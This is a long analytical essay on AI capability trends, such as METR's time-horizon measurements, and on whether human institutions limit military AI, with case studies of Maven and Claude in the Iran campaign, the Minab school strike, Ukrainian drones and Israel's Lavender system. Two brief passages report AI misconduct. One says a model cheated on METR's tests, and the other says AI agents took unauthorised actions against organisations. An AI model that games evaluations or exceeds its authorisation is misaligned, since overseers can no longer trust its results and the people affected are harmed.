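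The usual evidence that this has changed comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI. A system's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it has a 50% chance of success. An AI with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, however long the AI itself takes.

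METR (2026) found steady exponential growth in this measure, and recent estimates suggest the horizon doubles about every four months. Small improvements in reliability can help explain such fast growth, because they make much longer tasks possible. Aguirre notes that a system that is 97% reliable at each step completes a 20-step task only about half the time. At 99% reliability, it could complete a task of about 69 steps equally often.

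METR has struggled to find tasks that are long enough. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) said even its expanded task set was nearly saturated, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. The same page reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated when METR tested it in June. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

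Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but errors in those times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon.

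Time horizons measure the length of the tasks a system can finish, not how many kinds of task it can do. They are also based mostly on tasks that a computer can grade, which tend to be tidier than ordinary work.

METR tried to address that limitation in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI kept improving quickly on tasks where a computer could check the answer but remained weaker on tasks that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

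In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam thinks even the cautious reading of such tests is too generous. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work, which is messier than a benchmark. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He has little comparable data from Anthropic, so his conclusion may not hold for every leading company.

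Anthropic let METR examine its research for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports METR's estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Staff who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. The figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that the staff were too optimistic or that other parts of the research slowed them down. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) treats as most informative.

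People still direct the research. METR found that most of the acceleration came from researchers using AI as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised its conclusion in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions against real organisations.

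These systems are still limited, but they are much more general and autonomous than the systems in most of the existing evidence, which may not apply to them. A test of whether a 2023 chatbot could help someone plan an attack measured the value of its advice. A current agent can also do some of the work, so a reassuring result for the chatbot is weak evidence about the agent. Aguirre's confidence that institutions can manage tools is also out of date, because it applied only to tools no more powerful than those of early 2025. Evidence about a program that only recognises faces or steers a drone should stay relevant for longer, provided armies and police forces still use the same kind of program.

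## Why military effectiveness is said to come from human institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions limit AI's effects. They leave out military AI, but scholars of war have made a similar argument about it. These scholars think armies win through training, organisation and command, so AI can strengthen an army only as far as its people can use it. They rely on a theory of battle that predates the current wave of AI, and on an economic account of what machine learning contributes to a decision.

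### Biddle's theory of force employment

Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that neither technology nor numbers can explain who wins a land battle unless we know how each army fought. He calls this force employment, the way a military uses its people and weapons, including its doctrine, training, tactics and coordination.

By 1914 firepower had become so lethal that moving a mass of soldiers across open ground was suicidal. By 1918 some armies had worked out how to reduce their exposure, and Biddle calls their solution the modern system. Its tactical parts are:

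- Cover and concealment: soldiers use the ground to block enemy fire and to stay out of sight.
- Dispersion: they spread out, so that one shell can't kill many of them.
- Suppression: some of them fire to keep the enemy's heads down while others move.
- Independent manoeuvre: small units pick their own routes instead of advancing in a line.
- Combined arms: infantry, tanks and artillery work together, so that each makes up for the weaknesses of the others.

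On a larger scale, defenders hold back reserves to counterattack and arrange their positions in depth, so that attackers who break through the first line meet another. Attackers leave most of the front thinly manned in order to concentrate at one point. All this is hard to learn because dispersed soldiers have to make sensible decisions without an officer beside them. Governments can buy tanks much faster than they can train junior officers to use them well.

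Biddle tests the theory on battles where a count of equipment would predict the wrong result. One is Operation Goodwood, a British attack near Caen in Normandy in July 1944. The British had far more tanks than the Germans, controlled the air, and opened the attack with some 2,000 bombers. But they sent three armoured divisions forward on a narrow front, and the tanks outran the infantry and artillery meant to protect them. The Germans had prepared several belts of defences, with anti-tank guns hidden in villages and along a ridge, and had reserves ready to counterattack. The British gained about seven miles and lost several hundred tanks.

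In March 1918 the German army had hardly any tanks, and the technology of the time is supposed to have favoured the defence. But the Germans advanced about 40 miles, using new tactics against a British army that had put too many men near the front.

A few battles can't prove a general theory, and historians still dispute whether Montgomery, the British commander, wanted a breakthrough at Goodwood or only to tie down German armour. But the battle is a good example of an army with more and better equipment failing against a well-organised defence. The theory covers only mid- to high-intensity land war, so it doesn't apply to nuclear war, cyberattacks or terrorism, which cause much of the worry about limited AI.

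### What AI contributes to a military decision

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay use a different argument to reach a similar conclusion about AI. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, as it does in statistics, so it includes deciding whether a blurred shape in a photograph is a tank. Judgment means deciding how much each possible outcome is worth.

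Machine learning has made prediction much cheaper. When something gets cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, as cheaper bread increases demand for butter. Prediction is used with data and human judgment, so both become more valuable. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore conclude that armies that rely more on AI will also rely more on people.

The idea of judgment comes from *Prediction, Judgment and Uncertainty* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2017), which models a choice between a safe action, whose payoff is always the same, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the facts. Before an air strike, for example, a system might give a 90% chance that a building holds an enemy command post and a 10% chance that it holds only civilians. Let V be the value of destroying the command post, L the loss from killing the civilians, and zero the value of holding fire. Striking is better on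 average if 0.9V is greater than 0.1L, so L must be less than 9V. If a better system raises the probability to 99%, L can be up to 99V. But with either system, the commander must still judge how many times worse L is than V. If a system reports a hundred such buildings a day, the commander must make that judgment a hundred times, unless someone has fixed the ratio in advance.

Whether people can specify their judgments in advance affects who holds power in the organisation. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), a forerunner of the article, argues that if commanders can do this, machines can apply their judgments many times over and decisions will move to the top. If circumstances vary too much, more people in the field will have to make their own judgments. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect the second case to be more common in war, so even a corporal may need to understand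 local politics, assess whether the data behind a prediction are reliable, and repair the software.

The earlier paper also sorts military tasks into four cases by whether data are plentiful or sparse and whether judgment is well defined or difficult.

Machines can replace people when data is plentiful and the goal is clear. Goldfarb and Lindsay give the example of logistics and administration, which bureaucracies have already made orderly. Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, cites a civilian parallel from the 2022 article, the mining company Rio Tinto's use of self-driving trucks on predictable routes. The trucks need little human help there unless a road is closed or blocked.

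Automation is risky when the goal is clear but the data are sparse. An autonomous weapon with precise instructions to destroy enemy vehicles may still fire on civilians or friendly troops because it mistakes them for the enemy. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will give confident but wrong answers in another, and that its operators can't consistently spot the errors in time.

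Intelligence and planning often involve plenty of data but difficult judgments, so people and machines have to work together. Software can find every truck in a week of drone video, but an analyst still has to decide which trucks matter and notice when a change in the mission has made the video irrelevant.

People keep the advantage over AI in strategy and command, where data are sparse and judgments are difficult. For example, there are no data on how a particular enemy government will respond to an ultimatum it has never received, and the ministers sending it may disagree about what they would accept.

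Goldfarb and Lindsay think armies are most likely to face sparse data and difficult judgment during operations. But a task's conditions can change. New sensors can make data plentiful, and a government can make judgment easier by caring about fewer things.

### Why commercial success may not carry over to war

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) explains why data and judgment are much easier to obtain in business than in war. Companies share technical standards, courts enforce their contracts, and people behave fairly predictably. A ride-hailing company can automate its routing and billing because it has standardised maps and records of many earlier trips, but it still needs a driver to look after the passenger and cope with crowded streets.

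War takes place where no authority can enforce rules, and both sides lie and hide. Wars are also rare, so there are few examples to learn from. Lindsay adds that the outbreak of a war is evidence of unpredictability. If both sides had known how strong and determined the other was, they would normally have made a deal to avoid the losses of fighting, so at least one of them was probably mistaken.

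He then takes eight conditions under which machine learning works well, from a list by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, and compares them with war:

| Condition for automation | Lindsay's view of war |
|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs lead to well-defined outputs | Hundreds of factors interact |
| Large sets of examples exist | Exercises supply some, but each war has unique features |
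| Goals and feedback are clear | Goals are disputed and change |
| The task needs no long reasoning from common sense or broad knowledge | Most command decisions need both |
| Nobody needs a detailed explanation | Commanders demand reasons, and courts martial may investigate |
| Some error is tolerable | Often true, but not in a hostage rescue or nuclear operations |
| The pattern stays stable | Each side keeps changing its methods |
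| The task needs no physical skill | War is physically demanding |

Tolerance for error is the only requirement that looks easier to meet in war. AI also needs stability, but many people expect it to speed up war, and a faster war would change too quickly for AI to learn from it.

The list is partly out of date because Brynjolfsson and Mitchell drew it up before large language models existed. Those models can now carry out long chains of reasoning, draw on broad knowledge and explain their answers in writing, though the explanations may not reflect how they reached the answers. The fourth and fifth conditions are therefore much weaker obstacles now. Lindsay also dismisses artificial general intelligence as science fiction, which few people would now do so readily. But better reasoning doesn't supply facts that the enemy is hiding or stop the enemy from changing its methods.

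Lindsay illustrates that last difficulty with the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American programme of the 1980s to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from its computing panel because he thought nobody could write reliable software for it. The programmers would have to make assumptions about the enemy's missiles and decoys, and the enemy could change both on the day of battle. Military software usually becomes reliable because people repair it in the field, and Parnas mentioned debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs. Parnas was writing about an older kind of AI, but systems that learn from data face the same problem of preparing for an enemy who adapts.

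Armies already use automated sensors and armed drones, and Lindsay argues that these work because war always has some order. Armies have standard procedures, geography restricts both sides, and some conflicts have rules that both sides mostly respect. He expects automation to succeed where military life is most regular, in personnel, medicine, supply and some intelligence work. This makes the theory more plausible but also harder to test, because if an AI weapon performs well in battle, someone can always say that the task must have been more orderly than it looked.

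### How a slow step limits a fast one

Suppose an air force takes 10 hours to carry out a strike, from the first search for a target to the explosion. Identifying the target takes 2 of those hours, and checking it, getting approval, moving aircraft and attacking take the other 8. If AI makes identification 20 times faster, that step takes only 6 minutes, but the whole strike still takes 8.1 hours.

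If identification had taken 8 of the 10 hours, the same AI would have cut it to 24 minutes, and the whole cycle would take 2.4 hours. In general, if a step takes a fraction f of the original total time and becomes s times faster, the new total is the original total multiplied by (1 − f + f/s). Even infinitely fast identification could not reduce the first cycle below 8 hours or the second below 2.

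| Hours spent on identification | Cycle before AI | Cycle with AI | Strikes a day by one team, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 hours | 8.1 hours | 2.4 and about 3 |
| 8 | 10 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.4 and 10 |

These numbers are invented, but they show that we can't judge how much AI helps an army from a claim that it finds targets 20 times faster, unless we also know what was slowing the army down.

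The calculation assumes that the other steps stay as slow as before. An army could add staff to them, use AI for them too, or skip them. Suppose that in the second case, checking and approval take 1.5 of the remaining 2 hours. A commander who skips both cuts the cycle from 2.4 hours to 0.9 without any improvement in the AI. The slow human steps limit AI's effect only as long as people choose to keep them, and they may be the steps that prevent a strike on the wrong building.

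### The inference from institutions to bounded effects

The argument that institutions limit the danger from military AI can be set out like this:

1. Armies have benefited from new technology only as far as their institutions could use it.
2. AI supplies prediction, but military decisions also need data and judgment.
3. In war, good data and clear judgment are scarce, and only human institutions can supply them.
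4. So institutions limit how much military power limited AI can add.
5. So they also limit how much harm it can do.

The second premise is the most secure, because even a perfect predictor needs information and a purpose. The first has fairly good support in land war. The third is doubtful, and the last two steps don't follow as easily as they seem to.

#### Whether the dependence will last

An army that needed good officers to use tanks may need fewer of them to use AI, because AI, unlike a tank, can help plan the attack. Biddle's cases concern technologies that mostly move, shoot, sense or communicate, so they can't show what happens when a machine takes over part of the planning.

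Goldfarb and Lindsay reply by pointing to the history of automation. Industrial machines took over much of the action, digital sensors took over much of the data collection, and AI is now taking over prediction. Each change created more work for people elsewhere. Guided weapons, for example, let armies fight with smaller forces but required more complicated command and control. The pattern is real, but each stage leaves people fewer steps to move into, and after prediction the main one left is judgment. Lindsay recognises this difficulty in an interview published by Georgia Tech, where he asks when people will automate judgment, or whether parts of it can't be automated, and leaves the question open.

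Some of the dependence on people comes from rules rather than technical need. The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional education, cites an American directive of January 2023 that requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise judgment over the use of force. British and NATO policies also call for human oversight or responsibility. A government that thought it was losing a war could change such rules quickly.

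#### Whether AI could supply the data and the judgment

Armies don't have to build AI from scratch. According to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025), smaller states often can't afford the skilled people, computing power and good data needed to train usable models, but foundation models (large, broadly trained models that others can adapt) have lowered that barrier. A small army can now obtain much of what the developer's institutions produced without having similar institutions of its own. This weakens the third premise, but only for general knowledge. A model trained on every air defence manual would still lack current information, such as the location of a particular enemy's missiles.

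AI may also take over the work of military staffs, the officers who assess intelligence and turn a commander's intentions into plans. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* argues that AI could transform how armies plan and conduct operations. The US Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* is more cautious about language models in this role. If a program labels a vehicle as a tank, someone can in principle check the label and retrain the program if it was wrong. The paper considers trust a different kind of problem for systems that analyse intelligence or plan operations. An obvious reason is that nobody can rerun a campaign to see whether another plan would have worked.

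Lindsay replies that staff work constantly requires judgment, so less of it will be automated in practice than seems possible in theory. Whether this is right depends on what "judgment" means. A machine can't decide what a country should fight for and what it will sacrifice without somebody's preferences to work from, but staff officers rarely make those decisions. They mostly predict what their commander would want in situations the orders didn't mention. A model given enough of a general's orders and past decisions might become good at this.

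The theorists' claim is strongest in its narrowest form, that people have to supply the ultimate aims. But a few people might be enough, with machines applying their aims across a whole army. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that decisions would move to the top wherever commanders could specify judgment in advance. Such an army would still depend on human judgment, but hardly on an institution in the ordinary sense, and fewer soldiers might be in a position to refuse an order.

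#### Whether institutions multiply the effect

The claim that technology depends on institutions doesn't settle how much technology can add when the institutions are good. *From Data to Victory* (2026), in the American military journal Joint Force Quarterly, gives the example of British air defence in the Second World War. Radar was a huge help, but the flow of information and the system of command were just as important. That system made radar reports much more useful, and radar helped Britain hold off an air force trying to clear the way for an invasion.

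Defence IQ's *Advanced ISR sensors and their impact on 'Military Power'* (2017) explains that, in Biddle's own theory, technology and numbers can magnify or dampen the effects of force employment. He argues that the Gulf War of 1991 was lopsided because the Iraqis had prepared their positions badly, which made advanced American weapons devastating. He thinks the same weapons would have achieved much less against an enemy that used the modern system well.

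As a rough illustration, suppose an army's strength is the quality of its institutions multiplied by the quality of its technology. One army scores 3 for institutions and another scores 1, and both score 2 for technology, so their strengths are 6 and 2. If AI doubles both technology scores, their strengths become 12 and 4, and the gap between them grows from 4 to 8. In this example, the army with better institutions gains more from AI, and institutions set no upper limit on the gain. The fourth step of the argument therefore holds for badly organised armies but is much weaker for well-organised ones, which are also the most able to fight a large war.

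The theorists' best reply is that the enemy adapts. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that when an AI system solves one problem well, the enemy will present it with a different problem or corrupt its data. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes an early case from the Vietnam War, when American forces placed sensors in the jungles of Laos and used computers to track North Vietnamese supplies. The project was expensive and at best mildly successful, and people on the ground fooled it easily. War on the Rocks (2026) reports exercises in which strikes that relied on automated priorities went towards decoys while real threats moved freely. The force relying on those priorities lost about half its strength.

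Such cases fit Biddle's view that, since 1918, new technology has mainly increased the distance at which exposure is fatal, which makes hiding more valuable. Defence IQ thought in 2017 that newer technology, including sensors, justified reassessing parts of his account. If cheap sensors and AI could find almost everyone who tried to hide, much of the modern system would stop working. A well-trained army can adapt by learning to use decoys and jam signals, but this takes time and institutions, and civilians and poorly organised forces may never get the chance. The reply is therefore better at explaining why AI won't give one great power an easy victory over another than why it won't help a strong state crush a weak opponent.

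#### Whether limited effectiveness means limited harm

The last step of the argument is the weakest, because military effectiveness and harm differ. Biddle measures success by outcomes such as ground taken and losses inflicted and suffered. An army can do badly by that standard while killing enormous numbers of people. German bombing killed more than 40,000 British civilians in 1940 and 1941 without forcing Britain to surrender. A targeting system with a high error rate may be nearly useless for winning a war and still kill thousands of people by mistake.

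Even so, Lindsay expects AI to make wars longer and less decisive, with more suffering for civilians. One of his reasons is that war partly serves to reveal each side's resolve, meaning its willingness to bear losses, and a state that fights with robots reveals little about its resolve. Its enemy may test that resolve by attacking civilians, spreading the war to places without robots, or prolonging it. Lindsay thinks there is already some evidence of this in American drone campaigns. If he is right, the same adaptation that stops AI from winning a war quickly may increase the number of deaths.

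Institutions can also fail to supply the judgment that the theory assigns to them. *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) argues that in recent wars people have formally remained responsible for decisions made with AI, but incentives, political pressure and their tendency to trust the machine have undermined their oversight. This is the rubber-stamping that Narayanan and Kapoor expect when a person has to approve every action.

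A government may also not want its officers to exercise much judgment. In the air strike example, the commander had to weigh civilian deaths against the value of a target, which is difficult for anyone who cares about both. If he gives civilian deaths no weight, L is zero, and as long as ammunition is plentiful, striking is worthwhile if there is any chance that the building holds a command post. His judgment is then clear, and he can automate the decision without good data because he doesn't mind the errors. Under Goldfarb and Lindsay's economic model, AI would therefore be least limited when used by the people most willing to kill indiscriminately.

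## What recent wars show about AI's contribution

If Goldfarb and Lindsay are right, AI should help well-organised armies most and should not let them manage with fewer people. The wars in Iran, Ukraine and Gaza allow a rough test, because armies have used recent AI in all three. For each war we need to know what AI did, what people and organisations did, and what would probably have happened without AI. Most of the evidence comes from officials, soldiers and companies who have reasons to exaggerate or play down the software's role.

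### A thousand targets in a day

The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. Its forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to a Washington Post report cited in The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). They used the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds, to help with the strikes.

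Maven began in 2017 as a project to sort drone video. According to Airwars, a Central Command official said in February 2024 that it had helped identify targets for strikes on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a much broader system. Maven now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications in one display, instead of the eight or nine that commanders used to consult. It also finds the unit best placed to attack a target and proposes a route and a weapon. In late 2024 the military added Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, which planners can use to list targets by type and rank them. After a strike, the combined system can process damage reports and produce a new list within minutes, though people still decide what to attack.

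In an article for The Conversation, which Georgia Tech republished as *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran*, Jon Lindsay emphasized the role of institutions in these events. He argued that Claude is only a few years old, but America's ability to use it took decades of investment. Officers had already learned, through trial and error, to combine intelligence from many sources, compare ways of attacking a target and assess the damage afterwards. AI can contribute throughout this process only because large numbers of people keep it running.

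*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, accepts that the methods are old but says the United States had not carried out precision strikes at this rate in its modern history, and that AI seemingly made the difference. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the first day's total as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

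That figure is hard to reconcile with another official comparison. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the opening as nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). American forces carried out the earlier assault without Maven. The two comparisons may measure different things, but if Cooper's is even roughly right, AI didn't raise the number of strikes tenfold. Newer weapons and communications would also account for part of the doubling.

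The pace after the first day is also informative. The averages below come from dividing the published totals by the number of days.

| Period from 28 February | Targets US forces struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| To 11 March | 5,500 | About 460 |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | About 340 |

One likely reason for the fall is that staff had prepared many of the first day's targets beforehand, as air forces usually do with bases and other fixed sites. The number of aircraft, crews and missiles also limits how many targets a force can hit, however quickly software lists them. AI should help more later in a campaign, when the force is looking for mobile launchers and deciding what to hit again.

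Without AI, the United States would probably still have carried out a very large opening attack, but it would have found and ranked new targets more slowly. Lindsay is right that AI couldn't have done this for an army without the necessary staff, satellites and aircraft. But RUSI's point also holds, because a force that already had them became faster when it added AI. The Iran campaign therefore better fits the idea that good institutions multiply AI's effect than the idea that they cap it.

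### Twenty soldiers instead of two thousand

Maven's reported staff savings are the most direct evidence against the prediction that AI makes people more important. They come from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the corps developed its use of Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, about 20 soldiers using Maven were as efficient as the 2003 Iraq War's targeting cell of about 2,000 people. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* notes that many consider the 2003 cell the most efficient in American military history.

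A hundredfold saving would be a serious problem for Goldfarb and Lindsay, even if it were exaggerated several times over. But it comes from exercises, where the staff aren't under fire or fed false information for months. The two groups are also separated by two decades of improvements in computers and communications, of which AI is only one. The 20 soldiers don't include everyone the system needs, such as the engineers who maintain it, the satellite operators and the analysts who keep the databases up to date.

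Some of the work has therefore moved elsewhere, as the theory predicts, but it seems unlikely that all of it has. In targeting, at least, a small team can probably now do what used to take a very large one, though no comparable figure from actual fighting is public.

The Army eventually wants Maven and its users to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That is enough time to confirm that a recommendation looks reasonable, but not to find out whether the information behind it is ten years old.

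### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By the time of the attack it had its own walls and entrances, a playground and sports markings, all visible from above. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an intelligence analyst noticed some of these changes as early as 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility.

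In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike on a school in Iran, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* called the initial speculation about AI wrong. Bloomberg later gave a more complicated account, citing officials who knew the findings of the Pentagon's investigation. According to Hindustan Times' summary, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The order for an overwhelming first assault had also cut the time for checking targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had failed.

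The Pentagon has not published its report, so these accounts depend on anonymous officials. But according to all of them, people created the wrong record and approved the target, and nobody has shown that AI chose the school by itself. The same mistake could have happened without AI, just as bad intelligence led American bombers to hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

AI may still have made the mistake more likely. If Maven let commanders plan more strikes than people could check, and the staff assumed Maven was checking them, nobody would have caught the error. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's terms, the deaths were an accident with structural causes, and perhaps a good deal of negligence.

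In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) puts most of the blame on the Pentagon. The Biden administration hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, and the next administration eliminated their positions. Crootof also challenges the assumption that taking care to protect civilians makes an army less effective. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of civilian harm cases in Afghanistan, and that special operations missions succeeded more often as they harmed fewer civilians.

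Even if the institutional explanation is right, AI can still increase the number of mistakes by letting a military strike more targets. For example, an air force that wrongly identifies 1% of its targets would make one such mistake in 100 strikes. If AI halved the error rate but let the force strike 1,000 targets, it would make five. AI may also help prevent these errors. After the attack, Palantir built tools to search for inconsistencies in old intelligence, which could help if commanders use them for this and act on the results.

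### Ukraine

Drones now cause most casualties in Ukraine. Ukrainian and Western officials commonly put the share at 70% to 80% in 2025, though nobody can count precisely on a battlefield and the share varies along the front. These figures don't measure AI's contribution, because in most attacks a pilot steers the drone into the target by radio, watching its camera feed through goggles.

AI helps drones mainly when jamming cuts the radio link. Its autonomy is very narrow. The pilot usually chooses a target, and the software then follows it for the last few hundred metres. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, so one or two drones could do what had taken eight or nine. But of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024, only about 10,000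 were AI-enhanced.

Software that has to find its own target does much worse. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a Ukrainian developer says automatic targeting picks up less than half of targets because soldiers camouflage them. Crootof describes an American test in which eight Marines fooled a system trained to recognise Marines. Some turned somersaults, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree. Developers can retrain a system to recognise these tricks, but the Marines will then try new ones.

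Stephen Biddle argued in *Back in the Trenches* (2023), an essay in Foreign Affairs, that the war in Ukraine was largely continuous with earlier wars. Many people took tank losses there as proof of a revolution in warfare, but he noted that they were not unusual by the standards of the world wars. In 1943 Germany lost more tanks than it had owned at the start of the year. New weapons had not made successful attacks impossible either. Ukraine broke through near Kharkiv in 2022, where the Russian line was thin, and failed in the south in 2023 against deep, well-prepared defences. The difference was in force employment, or how the two sides used their troops and weapons, as his theory would predict.

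Biddle wrote this before small drones became the main cause of battlefield deaths. They have since made it extremely dangerous to move within many kilometres of the front, even in small groups, which is a bigger change than his essay suggests. He could reply that both sides have adapted by dispersing and hiding even more, as armies have done since 1918.

Without AI, the war would probably look much the same. Both armies would still have huge numbers of piloted drones, and they could still get around jamming by controlling drones through long fibre-optic cables. Ukraine's drone force depends on pilots, workshops and officers who quickly pass on what works. So far, the Ukrainian evidence mostly supports the institutional view of AI. It gives less support to the view that new technology in general makes little difference. AI's role may grow if guidance software becomes cheap enough to put in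 every drone.

### Gaza

Israel used AI in Gaza mainly to choose targets. A system called the Gospel recommended buildings to attack, and another called Lavender assessed which people were likely to be militants. According to Tech Brew, a former Israeli chief of staff said that one of the army's systems could generate about 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year before. That is a several-hundredfold increase, but AI wasn't the only cause. The army had also set up a new targeting directorate with hundreds of soldiers.

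The most detailed account of Lavender comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six intelligence officers for +972 Magazine in 2024. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and the army approved its use after a check found it was right about 90% of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was male. At that rate, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If 10% of the names were errors, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked.

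The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't determine which account is right, because the officers were anonymous and the army has not published its records. Both accounts could be partly true if the rules required an independent examination but it took 20 seconds in practice. GZERO Media reports a similar criticism that the army tested its systems, accepted the margin of error and then followed their recommendations with little scrutiny.

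Lindsay thinks Israel's loose rules of engagement probably raised the civilian death toll more than excessive trust in machines did. The New York Times reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. An army with such rules would have killed many civilians without any AI. But more people die under permissive rules when the army has more targets, and the supply of targets used to limit the number of strikes. The rules and the software made each other more deadly, so neither accounts for all the deaths on its own.

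### More strikes without a quicker victory

Armies measure the benefits of AI in targets found and minutes saved. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, distinguish this efficiency from efficacy, or success in achieving a war's aim. In the Iraq War of 2003, 68% of American munitions were precision weapons, compared with 8% in the Gulf War of 1991. But strikes aimed at Iraq's senior leaders missed them and killed more than 100 bystanders. In Afghanistan, years of data-driven targeting didn't stop the Taliban from retaking the country. When Barrett-Taylor and Wilde wrote, AI-assisted targeting had not made Russia collapse or Hamas surrender.

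None of this proves that the wars would have gone equally well without AI. But the harm has been large even without a quick victory. Gaza's health ministry has counted more than 70,000 deaths.

### Why a person in the loop may not help

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other evidence contradicts it. The standard military example is from 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Crootof, the ship's combat system had labelled the airliner as a fighter. The crew trusted the label even though they had data that should have made them doubt it, including the fact that a fighter is half the size of an airliner.

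Requiring a person to approve each decision won't help much if people start approving decisions without checking them, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that such a rule gives a false sense of security and that human involvement sometimes makes things worse. For example, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because the computer handles it better. Kahn favours training, testing and better-designed systems, which armies can impose on their users more easily than companies can.

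Such care is necessary because Maven often misidentifies objects. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, the system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Newer versions may well be more accurate, but that won't necessarily solve the problem, because people check a more accurate system less. The US Army War College paper on trust draws on research suggesting that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable.

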